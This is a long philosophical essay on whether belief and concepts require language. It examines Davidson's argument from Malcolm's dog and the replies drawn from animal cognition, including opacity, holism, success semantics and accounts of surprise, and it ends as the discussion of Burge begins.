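# Do Belief and Concepts Require Language? Davidson's Argument and the Replies from Animal Cognition

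## What Davidson claimed and what the claim depends on

Philosophers have long asked whether a creature without language can have beliefs, and for about fifty years much of the discussion has used the example of an imaginary dog. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm introduced the dog in "Thoughtless Brutes", an essay of 1972–3. It is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs flat out toward an oak tree, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog misses the swerve, goes to the oak, rears up with its paws on the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching from a window would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost surely be right.

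Donald Davidson (1917–2003), also an American philosopher, disagreed. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he retold Malcolm's story and argued that only a creature with language can have beliefs. His first doubts concerned the evidence. The people at the window see the dog running, pawing and barking. To infer a belief from this, they have to suppose that the dog wants the cat, that it went to the oak because of this desire and a belief about where the cat is, and that it is barking out of frustration. So anyone entitled to infer the belief is also entitled to infer desires and intentions. It is also unclear which belief to infer. The oak is the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson could make little sense of the question whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight.

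René Descartes drew a similar line between people and animals in the seventeenth century, on different grounds. He called speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body" and concluded that animals never speak because they have no thoughts to express. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, he first ruled out the other explanations. Animals do not lack the organs, since magpies and parrots can pronounce words, and people born deaf invent signs instead. They do not lack the intelligence, since speech takes so little that even the dullest human being manages it. Nor are they too young, as infants are, because they never start speaking as they grow up. In reply, Malcolm granted that a dog cannot have a thought suddenly occur to it, of the kind a person might put into a sentence, but he denied that this is any reason to doubt that the dog thinks the cat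 is in the tree.

Davidson discussed the dog in two papers. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), the dog is chasing a squirrel. Davidson's thesis there is that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another, and his argument that having a belief requires having the concept of belief comes only at the end. *Rational Animals* returns to the cat and makes that argument central. Davidson's position is further from Descartes's than it looks, because Descartes treated speech as evidence of thought and allowed that infants think before they can speak. Davidson made language a condition of having thoughts at all, so on his view neither a week-old infant nor a snail has beliefs.

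### What counts as a belief, and what counts as a language

Belief is one of the propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at something that can be true or false. A person can believe, hope, or fear that it will rain, and these are different attitudes with the same object, that it will rain. Philosophers disagree about what such an object is (a sentence, a set of possible worlds, a state of affairs), but Roskies (2015) points out in *Davidson on Believers* that one can ask whether animals have propositional attitudes without settling that. To believe something is to take it to be true, which is why a belief can be mistaken. Davidson used "thought" for all the propositional attitudes, and "rational" for any creature that has them, even if its attitudes are confused or absurd.

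On Davidson's account, a creature can tell colours and shapes apart, learn to find more food, and respond to a new stimulus as it learned to respond to an old one, without having any thought that is true or false. Having the concept of a tree also takes more than sorting trees from other things. It means being able to think of something as a tree, and for Davidson that takes many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and burn, though there is no fixed list. The concept of belief is the idea of a state that can be true or false.

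In Davidson's slightly unusual sense, a creature has language if it can speak and can interpret the speech of others as expressing their thoughts. *Thought and Talk* gives more weight to interpreting. Two speakers need not share a language in the ordinary sense, provided each can work out what the other means. A signalling system that could serve only one purpose would not qualify as language, because anyone who understands a sentence can put it to almost any use, such as informing, lying, teasing or telling a story. Davidson did not require a sentence for every thought. He accepted that people have thoughts they cannot find words for, and perhaps some for which no words exist.

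### The main argument

With those terms in place the argument of 1982 is short.

1. Every propositional attitude needs a background of beliefs.
2. Having a belief requires the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief requires language.

Conclusion: a creature without language has no propositional attitudes.

The argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. By the first premise, a creature with any propositional attitude, such as a fear that the cat will come back, has beliefs. By the second, a creature with beliefs has the concept of belief, and by the third, a creature with that concept has language. It follows that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes.

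Davidson counted only two steps, because he thought he had already established the first premise. He based that premise on holism, the view that a belief has its content only through its links with many other beliefs. He supported the second premise by appealing to surprise, which he took to involve discovering that one had believed something false. He supported the third by appealing to triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. He put the word "argument" in quotation marks and said that his reasoning could be challenged at several points.

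The consequences for Davidson's argument depend on which premise is false. If the second is false, a dog might believe that the cat is in the oak without having the concept of belief, so whether that concept requires language would be irrelevant. If only the third is false, a dog would still need the concept of belief to have beliefs, but some animals without language might have that concept, namely any that understand that a creature can be wrong. If only the first is false, a creature might have simple wants or fears without beliefs, but Davidson's conclusion would still hold for belief.

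The argument can also fail even if each premise is true on some reading. Roskies argues that the phrase "concept of belief", which appears in the second and third premises, does not mean the same thing in both. On a weak reading, the concept is a bare sense that the world may be other than one takes it to be, while on a strong reading it is the ability to ascribe false beliefs to others. Roskies concludes that no single reading makes all the premises true, and that the argument is invalid if the meaning changes between premises.

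Applying the conclusion to Malcolm's dog requires one more premise, that dogs have no language. Roskies grants this premise for animals generally, reasoning that a counterexample, such as a talking parrot that really understood speech, would only add one more species to those that think and would not affect the link between thought and language.

### Interpreting a stranger

The argument rests on Davidson's account of how people understand one another. He asked what it would take to understand a speaker with no translator and no prior knowledge of the speaker's language or beliefs, a task he called radical interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the difficulty as circular, because the interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what the words mean, and needs to know what the words mean to work out what the speaker believes.

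The standard example comes from W. V. Quine, Davidson's mentor, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* works through it. A rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unknown language calls out "Gavagai!" The speaker may mean that there is a rabbit and believe that there is, or the word may mean "cat" and the speaker may have mistaken the rabbit for one. Since the shout fits both interpretations, the interpreter chooses between them by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about things in plain view. The interpreter thus assigns a meaning and a belief together, taking the word to mean "rabbit" and the speaker to believe that a rabbit has just gone by. If this guess fits enough further shouts, the interpreter can treat a "Gavagai!" aimed at a cat in poor light as a mistake about the animal.

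Davidson called the assumption the principle of charity. It holds that a speaker's beliefs mostly fit together logically, and that the simplest of them are mostly true and are about the things that cause them. The name is slightly misleading, since the assumption has nothing to do with kindness. There would be nothing to interpret if an interpreter could find no consistency in what someone said and did.

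The cat in poor light is the part of the example that matters for the main argument. An interpreter has to distinguish what a speaker holds true from what is true, and attribute any difference to error. In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson maintained that the interpreter ascribes beliefs to account for this difference, and that we understand the concept of belief only through this use of it. If so, a creature that never interprets speech never acquires the concept, which is the third premise.

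Davidson thought an interpreter could not do the same for the dog by using its behaviour in place of words, because behaviour would provide too little evidence. Someone who takes an apple when offered an apple and a pear may prefer apples, red things, whatever is on the left, or whatever looks more expensive. Repeated trials make some of these readings more likely than others, and speech narrows the possibilities much further, but Davidson doubted that trials alone could settle how the chooser sees the options.

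Roskies doubts that this makes language special. People and animals share much behaviour that an observer can interpret, and Davidson would hardly have denied beliefs to a person who merely kept silent. Evidence can also be good without being decisive. A rash is evidence of Lyme disease, although many people with rashes do not have it. This seems right, and Davidson concedes much of it. He said that the difficulty of telling one belief from another without speech was not an argument that speechless creatures have no beliefs. He needed the three premises to argue for that conclusion.

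### No beliefs, unknowable beliefs, simple beliefs

Disputes about Davidson often go wrong because three claims about animals are easily confused. The first is that animals have no beliefs. The second is that, even if they do, nobody could ever be justified in saying what they believe. The third is that animals have beliefs, but only simple ones, different in kind from those that language makes possible.

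Davidson's main argument, if sound, supports the denial that animals without language have beliefs. The example of the oldest tree in sight supports only the doubt about what animals believe. Moving from that doubt to the denial requires assuming that what nobody can verify does not exist, and Davidson said he was not assuming this. Even the doubt has persuaded few people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), critics answer that the beliefs of other people raise similar problems, and that controlled experiments can reveal a good deal about how an animal understands its surroundings.

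Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, presents Davidson as a radical sceptic who never meant to deny that animals think, only to say that we can never confirm it. On this reading, we are justified in talking about Fido's beliefs only as a practical way to predict what Fido will do. Davidson did say something close to this last claim. He imagined an observer who can explain a heat-seeking missile's behaviour only by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may be justified in talking this way but is wrong, because the relevant desires belonged to the people who built the missile. Davidson admitted that animals behave much more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better explanation of their behaviour than one in terms of beliefs and desires. His point was that an explanation can be useful, and even the best we have, without being true.

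But the sceptical reading is hard to square with the text. In the same passage of *Rational Animals*, Davidson says that if language supplies something necessary for thought, we can go on explaining the behaviour of speechless creatures in this way while "recognizing that such creatures do not actually have propositional attitudes". He then sets out to say what language supplies. Couto also quotes Davidson's remark in *Thought and Talk* that what he had just outlined was only a proposal, which nobody need accept. In context, the remark is about a different idea, that having a thought is being disposed to utter certain sentences, which Davidson drops before giving his own argument. Couto does have a point about how much Davidson took himself to have proved, since Davidson asserted that speechless creatures lack propositional attitudes but admitted that he could not demonstrate every step toward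 that conclusion.

Malcolm held roughly that animals have only simple beliefs. In his example, a dog believes that the cat went up the oak and lacks only the awareness that it believes this, which Malcolm thought required language. Davidson agreed that thinking about thoughts requires language, but he denied that a creature could have beliefs without being able to think about thoughts, so their disagreement is about the second premise.

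### What Davidson did not claim

Davidson asked what makes anything rational. He did not try to decide whether dolphins, apes or human embryos are rational, or whether only their origin keeps computers from being rational. He believed that only humans have language, or anything enough like it, but he treated this as a separate opinion. If dolphins turned out to have language, that would not count against his thesis. He also did not think that thinking is just talking to oneself, or that thoughts can be reduced to behaviour or to events in the brain. He agreed that the complaint of anthropocentrism was fair, but said it should not be aimed at him, since he was only describing a feature of certain concepts.

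Davidson also denied that his thesis justifies treating animals less kindly. "I see no reason to be less kind to those without thoughts or language", he wrote, adding "on the contrary". Roskies is more uneasy about the thesis's moral consequences. People have long used claims of human uniqueness to excuse cruelty to animals, and Roskies thinks that what we owe animals depends at least partly on their capacities for thought as well as feeling.

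## Can a belief have a definite content without words?

Before giving his main argument in *Rational Animals*, Davidson raised two difficulties about Malcolm's dog. Both concern the content of a belief, meaning exactly what the believer takes to be true. One starts from how people report beliefs, and the other from how beliefs depend on each other.

### The oldest tree in sight

In most sentences, we can swap one term for another that refers to the same thing without making a true sentence false. If the cat is in the oak, and the oak is the oldest tree in sight, then the cat is in the oldest tree in sight. Belief reports are an exception. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sam may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, although Franklin was both. Philosophers call this feature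 opacity. The usual explanation is that we report a belief partly to convey how the believer thinks of something, and Sam may never have thought of Franklin as a postmaster.

Davidson applied this to the dog by asking whether it thinks that the cat went up that oak, up the oldest tree in sight, or up the same tree as last time. A person could believe one of these and doubt the others, and we could find out by asking. But the dog's behavior, running to the oak and barking, fits all three. Davidson treated opacity as a sign that we are talking about propositional attitudes. So if we stop caring which description fits the dog, he thought it questionable whether we are still ascribing a belief.

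Couto gives the example of Fido, a dog who wags his tail because his owner, the president of the United States, is home. Fido obviously doesn't believe that the president is in the White House, but if that is obvious, we already know something about how he thinks. Dogs have no idea of presidents or of the ages of trees, so some descriptions of their beliefs are plainly worse than others, even though dogs can't speak. But many descriptions remain after we rule out the bad ones. Fido might think of his owner as a familiar smell, as the one who brings food, or in some way for which we have no words.

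### What else the dog would have to believe

Davidson anticipated the reply that we can report a belief about the tree without specifying how the dog thinks of it, as in "Of that oak, the dog thinks that the cat went up it." He answered that even such a report implies that the dog can pick out the tree somehow, and he asked what description would suit a dog. To think of the tree as a tree, or of the cat as a cat, the dog needs the general beliefs that Davidson thought such concepts require, such as that cats climb and scratch. It also needs particular beliefs, such as that the cat it saw a moment ago is still nearby.

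Davidson's reason was that a belief gets its subject from the beliefs around it. In *Thought and Talk* he asked whether some ancient people really believed that the Earth was flat. The Earth as we know it is one of several large, cool bodies circling a very large, hot star, and someone who believed none of this may not have had the Earth in mind. Davidson left the question open, wanting only to show that the fewer true beliefs a person has about a thing, the less clear it is that they are thinking of it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this means that unless the dog has enough background beliefs, nothing entitles us to say that its belief is about a cat rather than the surface of a cat or a brief stage in a cat's life.

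The argument so far rests on holism, which is also the basis for the first premise of Davidson's main argument. The preliminary argument adds a claim about evidence. Davidson thought that wherever we start, we soon reach beliefs that we have no idea how to look for in a creature that cannot speak, such as a dog's belief that trees need water.

This question is slightly unfair, because Davidson himself said there is no fixed list of necessary beliefs about trees. If he is right, the lack of evidence for a belief about water matters little. The dog may believe that trees are solid, that cats go up them and that dogs can't follow. Where a dog looks when a cat vanishes near a tree is some evidence about beliefs like these, though not decisive evidence.

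Davidson said that both arguments suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". This is a weaker claim than that animals have no beliefs, and it doesn't specify how much thought counts as "much". Finding a way to test a dog's general beliefs would answer the holism argument's claim about evidence, but it would not refute the first premise, that every propositional attitude needs a background of beliefs.

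### Why a public language?

Roskies thinks that the appeal to opacity and the related appeal to the definite content of thoughts rest on a simple fallacy. The fallacy is to infer that propositional attitudes require language because both have some property. This would follow only if nothing but language had the property. Bats and aeroplanes both fly, for example, but bats do not need aeroplanes. Roskies also questions whether all human beliefs have a definite content.

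The charge is fair against anyone who tries to prove in this way that thought depends on language. It does less damage to what Davidson wrote in 1982, because he used opacity to question our confidence in a report about the dog and said outright that he had not demonstrated that thought needs language.

Roskies points out that even if only something like a language could have the required property, this would not give Davidson what he needs, because the language could be internal. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that thinking takes place in a language of thought, a system of symbols in the head with its own words and grammar, and that a creature can have one without speaking or understanding any public language. Such a language would produce opacity. A dog might have one inner symbol for the tree it is looking at and another for the tree where it lost the cat last week,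 and fail to connect them even if they stand for the same tree. It would then believe something of the tree under one symbol but not the other.

On Fodor's theory, then, a belief can have definite content without speech. The theory does not help an observer work out exactly what a dog believes, since the observer has no access to the dog's inner symbols, and dogs may not have any. But Davidson's argument requires that definite content be impossible without public speech, and the mere possibility of an inner language shows that the opacity of belief reports does not establish this.

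### Saying what a belief is about

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong defended the kind of report that Davidson thought insufficient. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), he proposed that when we say a dog believes its master is at the door, we mean that the dog has a belief of the form R(a, b), where a is the dog's own idea of the individual we call its master, b is its own idea of the thing we call the door, and R is its idea of a relation that holds between the same, or nearly the same, pairs of things as the relation we call "at". We do not mean to say how the dog thinks of its master or of doors. Armstrong thought the belief had an exact content that could be discovered, though this might take animal psychologists generations.

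Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, raised two objections. The lesser one is that English has no such way of talking. Even in loose reports, we may swap names for the same thing, but not predicates that happen to apply to the same things. Suppose Jones believes the department chairman is going to audit his class, and by chance the people who will audit it are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow, on any reading, that Jones believes the chairman has seen a giant panda born in captivity. Stich admitted that we can easily fix this by inventing a verb, "believes*". A creature believes* something when an ordinary, opaque belief report whose terms pick out the same things is true of it.

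That repair presupposes that some opaque report is true of the dog, even if nobody knows which. Stich's deeper objection was that research could never supply such a report. His example is Fido, who sees his master bury a meaty bone and digs at the spot. Fido shows no interest in the collar bone of a blue whale, and a plastic bone coated in flavoured soy protein would fool him. Suppose psychologists discovered all the shapes, textures and chemicals, P1 to Pn, that set off Fido's reaction to bones. Stich thought that Fido, faced with an object that has these properties, would not believe that there is a bone in front of him, since we would not attribute that belief to a person who knew as little about bones. He also thought Fido would not believe that there is an object in front of him with P1 to Pn, because that would take some knowledge of geometry and organic chemistry.

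I think Stich is right that such a list would not give us Fido's point of view. But a report can be useful without giving anyone's point of view. Starzak and Newen argue this in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, using an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Little Davy comes home crying after his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy does not know that his teacher is Mexican, but the report still explains why he is crying.

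So Armstrong explains how we can say something true and useful about the dog's belief without specifying how the dog thinks of the things the belief is about. This partly answers the opacity argument. It doesn't answer the holism argument, because Davidson doubted that we are entitled to say even what those things are.

### The blue box

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff were more hopeful about discovering how an animal thinks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they proposed that researchers study what an animal can tell apart under various conditions, and then stipulate that the words in their reports mean no more than the animal's behaviour supports.

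In an invented example, a monkey has learned which of two boxes has food under it. The food is under the blue box on the left, not the yellow box on the right. The monkey goes straight to the food each time, but we cannot yet tell whether it expects food under the blue box or under the box on the left. The experimenter now removes the food, so that its smell cannot guide the monkey, and swaps the boxes out of the monkey's sight. If the monkey goes right, to the blue box, it is following the colour or something else that moved with the box. If it goes left, it is following the position. "The blue box" and "the box on the left" first described the same object, just as "that oak" and "the oldest tree in sight" did. After the swap they describe different boxes, so the monkey can show by its choice, without words, which one it expects to have food.

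Suppose an animal chose the blue box from a pair. It may have been following the colour, or looking for the darker box, a scratch on the side, or that individual box. The experimenter can rule out these alternatives one at a time, using a new blue box without the scratch and a grey one that is just as dark.

Other questions remain however many choices we observe. The monkey's choices may not show whether it thinks of the thing as a box, as a cover with something under it, or just as something to lift. A physicist's description of the light that the surface reflects might fit every choice as well as "blue" does. We can rule out that description because we already know that monkeys know no physics, not because of the choices. A monkey that merely associated blue with food, and believed nothing, might also go to the same box.

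José Luis Bermúdez offered a method, known as success semantics, for working out the content of a belief from behaviour. On this view, a true belief is one that leads a creature with a given desire to act in a way that satisfies that desire. We can therefore find out what a creature believes by asking what would have to be true for its action to succeed. The monkey wants food and lifts the blue box. It will get food only if there is some under the box, so it believes that there is. The method also works for false beliefs. Climbing the oak would bring Malcolm's dog nearer to the cat only if the cat were up there, so the dog falsely believes that the cat is there.

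This rule alone is not enough to distinguish a belief about the blue box from a belief about the box on the left. Before the swap, food under the blue box and food under the box on the left are the same state of affairs, so the monkey succeeds in the same circumstances whichever way it thinks of them. Bermúdez accepted this in *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Modes of Presentation* (2003), a chapter of his book *Thinking Without Words*. He treated working out which things a creature thinks about as only a first stage, since it can grasp one state of affairs in many ways. Something like the swap is needed to find out which way the monkey thinks of the box. Another difficulty is that lifting the box gets the food only if nobody has glued the box to the floor, and it would be strange to say that the monkey believes that nobody has.

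Davidson could accept all these results and still deny that the monkey has the concept of blue. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, quotes Davidson's remark that an animal may tell cats from everything else and still lack the concept of a cat. Allen agreed that sorting is not enough and looked for further signs, such as an animal detecting some of its own sorting errors. He called this an empirical approach, but Parellada answers that counting such an animal as having a concept is a proposal about what concepts are. This seems right to me, and it means some of the disagreement would remain even if both sides agreed about everything the monkey does.

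### Thoughts that do not divide into words

Jacob Beck accepts that animals think, but he explains the difficulty differently in "Why We Can't Say What Animals Think" and in an essay for a general audience, *Can we really know what animals are thinking?* (Beck 2019). The essay describes a chimpanzee named Sarah, who chose a stick rather than a key when she saw a person struggling to reach some bananas, and chose the key when the person was stuck in a cage. The researchers concluded that she had the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge, but others immediately objected that these human concepts might not fit how she saw things. Sarah also learned a simple language, but this did not settle the matter, because working out what she thought now required working out what her words meant. Beck concludes that animals' inability to speak is not what makes their thoughts hard to report.

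Beck's own answer starts from Quine's work on translation. We can translate a foreign sentence largely because we can match its words with ours. Hearing German speakers accept "Schnee ist weiss" (snow is white) tells us little by itself, but learning which other sentences containing those words they accept or reject narrows down what each word means. Beck suggests that animal thoughts have parts too, but parts that match none of our words. He compares putting them into words with translating the Mona Lisa. "A woman smirking slyly" is roughly right, but there are many ways to smirk slyly, and the painting shows only one. A list of the colours at thousands of points would let someone reproduce the picture, but the list would not be about a woman. Stich's list of properties for Fido's bones fails in much the same way.

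If Beck is right, an animal's belief may have a definite content even though no sentence of ours expresses it exactly. The answer to this section's question would then be yes, but we could never give an exact example. The weak point is the claim about structure. In the essay, Beck supports it by noting that animals who learn some language never master the recursive syntax of a three-year-old, the ability to build phrases inside phrases without limit. This is evidence that their thoughts are less complex than ours, but not that no part of an animal's thought matches any of our words. Starzak and Newen cite the grey parrot Alex, who could classify one object as red, as round and as wooden, and could recognise the same properties in other objects. Parts of thought that recombine like this look rather like our adjectives, though Alex had learned some English words and so isn't an example of a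 creature without words. Crelier (2020) argues that progress in the study of animal minds presupposes that language can express animal thoughts.

Beck says in his earlier paper that people also fail to find the right words for some of their own mental states, namely those in the basic systems for tracking things like objects and numbers, and that they distort these states when they try. If he is right, a poor fit with words is no reason to deny that an animal has beliefs, because we would then have to deny some of our own.

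### How much must two believers share?

The holism argument faces an objection based on human beliefs. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that a strong enough holism would prevent any two people from having a belief about the same thing. No two people have all the same background beliefs about cats. If all of these background beliefs determine what a belief is about, then a vet and a child who both say "the cat is in the tree" believe different things, and neither can disagree with the other. Most philosophers would reject the theory rather than accept this conclusion.

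Davidson's statements leave it unclear whether the objection applies to him. He wrote that a thought cannot change its place in the logical network of other thoughts without becoming a different thought, which sounds like the strong view. But he also denied that there is a fixed list of required beliefs, which allows two people to share a concept while differing about a great deal. The charitable reading is the weaker view, on which their beliefs must largely overlap but need not match perfectly.

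The weaker view avoids Fodor and Lepore's objection, but it is much less useful for arguing that dogs lack beliefs, because it leaves open how large the overlap must be. Starzak and Newen observe that we explain the actions of people who lived two thousand years ago by their beliefs, although they lacked many of ours, and that all such explanations are approximate. We adjust for the believer without noticing. We can say that a three-year-old is painting a picture for Uncle Bob because she believes he is coming tomorrow, without supposing that she can define "uncle". A dog shares far fewer of our beliefs than the child does, but on this view that makes reports of its beliefs rougher, and there is no obvious point at which they become false.

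### A little bit they do

Stich was less comfortable with rough reports, and he thought the question itself was misguided. We explain why a man fetches a beer by saying that he wants one and believes there is one in the refrigerator, and we explain why Fido scratches at the door in the same way. Given how closely people and higher animals are related, it would be surprising if this kind of explanation worked only for people. But we cannot say what Fido believes. Stich held that we can state the content of someone's belief only if we share many beliefs with them, whereas Davidson required that most of the believer's background beliefs be true.

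Stich did not infer that Fido has no beliefs. If a scientist from the distant future taught a theory unlike anything we know, we could not say what the scientist believed, but it would be absurd to conclude that the scientist believed nothing. In Stich's view, we ordinarily think of beliefs as states that combine with desires to produce action and that have a content we can state. These two features nearly always occur together in the people around us. Animals have states with the first feature but not the second, and our ordinary idea of belief doesn't determine which feature matters more.

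If a belief must have a content that we can state, whether a creature has beliefs depends on how much it resembles us, and Stich thought a serious science of behaviour could have no use for such a distinction. If a belief need not have such a content, we have to accept beliefs that we cannot call true or false. Stich took his answer to his title question, "Do Animals Have Beliefs?", from his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

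The second cost may be smaller than Stich supposed. A belief may have truth conditions even if we cannot state them, and the future scientist's theory is presumably true or false whether or not we understand it. Starzak and Newen add that we can often discover that an animal has something like beliefs before we know what they are. An ant responds to the smell of oleic acid on a dead nestmate in only one way, by carrying the body out. A piping plover can learn which people are harmless, but whenever it takes something near its nest for a predator, it pretends to have a broken wing to lure the intruder away. Rats are more flexible. After training in a maze with eight arms, rats that find ordinary food in one arm in the morning can expect chocolate in another at midday, and they can learn new rules of this kind quickly. The more ways an animal can combine a piece of information with other information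 and with different desires, the more its state resembles a belief. This would not have persuaded Davidson, who had already granted that animals can learn and generalise without having thoughts that are true or false.

Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, looks for a position between lingualism, the view that thought requires a public language, and what he calls mentalism, the view that animal thoughts differ from ours only in degree, because animals perceive different things. His position, which he also finds in common sense and in Wittgenstein, is that animals can have thoughts, but only simple ones. He thinks that Davidson's points about opacity, concepts and holism help show how far thought requires language, but that none of them rules out simple thoughts. This is compatible with Davidson's own verdict on his preliminary arguments, since a creature without much thought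 may still have some.

Even the simple reports are, in Glock's word, "incongruous", because the words we use in them have connections that go far beyond anything the animal does. If we say that the monkey thinks the food is under the blue box, "blue" contrasts with dozens of other colour words, and "box" means a thing that people make to keep other things in. The monkey's behaviour supports only a small part of this.

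## Does having a belief require the concept of belief?

Suppose the monkey that lifts the blue box does believe there is food under it, even if our words describe that belief badly. According to Davidson's second premise, the monkey can believe this only if it has the concept of belief. Malcolm thought a dog could have beliefs without that concept, and few philosophers have sided with Davidson against him. But it is hard to say exactly where Davidson's reasoning goes wrong, and his critics do not all agree.

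### The missing coin

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson introduces his argument with another imaginary animal, taken from Donald Weiss's reply to Malcolm. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth alone, has no language and never meets any other creature. People watching through one-way mirrors see him heat a piece of shiny metal in a fire, hammer it and find it no softer than when it was cold. He tries again more slowly, with the same result. He paces, then sits and stares for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, piles wood on the fire, heats the metal again and hammers it out. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson thought that Weiss's wording assumed what it was meant to show, but that Weiss had found the right issue, whether Arthur was surprised. If Arthur was surprised, Davidson argued, he has both beliefs and thoughts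 about those beliefs.

In Davidson's own example, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson held that he could have been startled without having any beliefs, but not surprised. To be surprised, he must be aware of a contrast between what he used to believe and what he believes now, and so come to believe that his earlier belief was false. Simply ceasing to believe in the coin is not enough. The belief that his earlier belief was false is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief. It also requires the idea of objective truth, because what was in his pocket made the earlier belief false, regardless of what he thought was there.

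Davidson claimed that having any single belief requires having many others, and that no creature can have so many without being open to some surprises that involve judging a belief to be false. He was inclined to think that every surprise involves such a judgment, but he did not insist on it. Nor did he claim that all thinking is self-conscious, or that people have a further belief about each of their beliefs.

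The doubtful step in Davidson's argument is the one from belief to surprise. He supports it by saying that if he believes he has a coin, something might happen that would change his mind. That seems true of any belief. But he also says that surprise involves more than a change of mind, and if it does, the fact that believers can change their minds does not show that they can be surprised. The argument works only if "surprise" has the same meaning throughout. If it means whatever reaction a believer has when things turn out differently from what it expected, the reaction may not involve any thought about beliefs. If it means a reaction that includes such a thought by definition, some believers may not be capable of it.

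### Being wrong and finding out

The coin example involves three things that could happen separately. Before Davidson checks his pocket, his belief that it holds a coin is false, but nothing in his mind reflects the error. When he looks, he registers a conflict between what he expected and what he sees. He may then judge that he was wrong. Being wrong requires only a state that can be false. Registering a conflict also requires some way for new information to conflict with old. Only the judgement that he was wrong clearly requires the concept of belief.

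Registering a conflict is different from judging that one was wrong, but the two are easily confused because a creature can correct a good deal while thinking only about the world. Suppose Davidson believed this morning that there was a coin in his pocket, and he now finds the pocket empty. If the coin fell through a hole an hour ago, his belief this morning was true, and he should conclude that the coin has gone. If there never was a coin, he should conclude that the pocket was empty this morning too. Someone who can tell these cases apart looks much like someone who can tell a change in the world from a mistake. Yet both conclusions are about the pocket, and neither includes the thought that he had believed otherwise.

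According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle and Michael Tye accept that beliefs are by nature open to revision when the senses supply evidence for or against them. They deny that a creature must be aware of revising its beliefs, or have the concept of belief, to revise them. If Malcolm's dog saw the cat in the maple and ran across, the dog would have changed its belief about which tree the cat was in without needing to think "I was wrong about the oak." People do much the same when they reach for the keys on the hook, find the hook empty and look on the table.

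The example of the keys does not refute Davidson, because he never said that each change of mind requires a thought about one's beliefs. He said only that whoever has beliefs must be capable of such thoughts, and people looking for their keys are capable of them. So human examples cannot settle whether a creature without this ability would have beliefs. But if the concept of belief plays no part in most of our own changes of mind, Davidson's view leaves it unclear why the same changes in a creature without the concept would not be changes of belief.

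### Surprise without thoughts about thoughts

The philosopher Peter Carruthers answered the coin example with a rival account of surprise. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a mechanism in the head takes in two contents, that there is a coin in the pocket and that there is no coin in the pocket. Both are about the pocket, not about what anyone believes. Because they conflict, the mechanism widens the eyes, directs attention to whatever gave the evidence that the coin is missing, and releases chemicals into the blood that heighten alertness. On this account, being surprised is being aware of these changes, and it doesn't involve the thought that an earlier belief was false.

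On this account, surprise still differs from being startled. A loud bang may also widen a creature's eyes, but it does so whether or not the bang conflicts with anything the creature had taken to be the case.

A surprise mechanism could respond to conflicts with beliefs in particular without representing the beliefs as beliefs. A conflict between any two contents is not enough for surprise, since someone who merely imagines a coin in an empty pocket is not surprised to find none. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, call a state higher-order only if it represents another mental state. The thought that the left-hand line is longer is first-order, since it is about a line, while the thought that I am uncertain whether it is longer is higher-order. One process can monitor or even control another without representing it. Part of the attention system, for instance, keeps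 checking unattended sights and active memories for anything relevant. Nobody supposes that it represents them as sights or memories, since it deals only with what they are about. A surprise mechanism could likewise deal only with what beliefs are about, provided that it receives its input only from them.

People who find a pocket empty often say "I thought I had a coin", which seems to support Davidson. But Carruthers and Williams, writing about uncertainty, give a reason to be careful with such reports. People interpret minds, including their own, so readily that they will explain a choice afterwards by saying they were unsure. This is not evidence that they were thinking about their uncertainty when they chose. The same could be true of surprise, since the thought about the belief may come a moment after the surprise rather than being part of it.

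Mathematical measures of surprise also do not require a system to have the concept of belief. One common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability a system had given to what it then observes. A system that was 95 per cent sure of the coin gave an empty pocket a probability of one in twenty, so finding the pocket empty scores about 4.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 20). If the system had given a coin and no coin equal probabilities, it would score one bit. Other measures track how far an observation shifts the system's probabilities. To calculate any of them, a system needs probabilities for states of the world, but it does not need to represent itself as having beliefs. Davidson could fairly object that such a number is not what he meant by surprise.

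Some psychological work sounds closer to Davidson. *Learning From Surprise* treats a person's level of surprise as a metacognitive signal, one about their own thinking, that indicates how well they can explain new information. But a signal can vary with how well someone is explaining something without being a thought about explanation, just as a high temperature can be a sign of fever in a patient who has never heard of fever. Proust (2019) argues that the prefix in "metacognition" misleadingly suggests a representation of a representation, and that a creature can monitor its own thinking without representing its mental states as such. Carruthers and Williams use the word more strictly, for processes that do represent the creature's own cognitive states in some way. Neither use implies that being surprised requires the concept of belief.

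If Carruthers is right, Davidson's argument fails at the step from surprise to the concept of belief. That would not show that dogs have beliefs, because Carruthers's account starts with a creature that already has them and explains how it could be surprised.

### Seeing an objective world

Tyler Burge made a more general objection in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). Davidson had argued that belief requires the idea of an objective world, and Burge replied that a creature can represent an objective world without having that idea. His main evidence comes from the science of perception.

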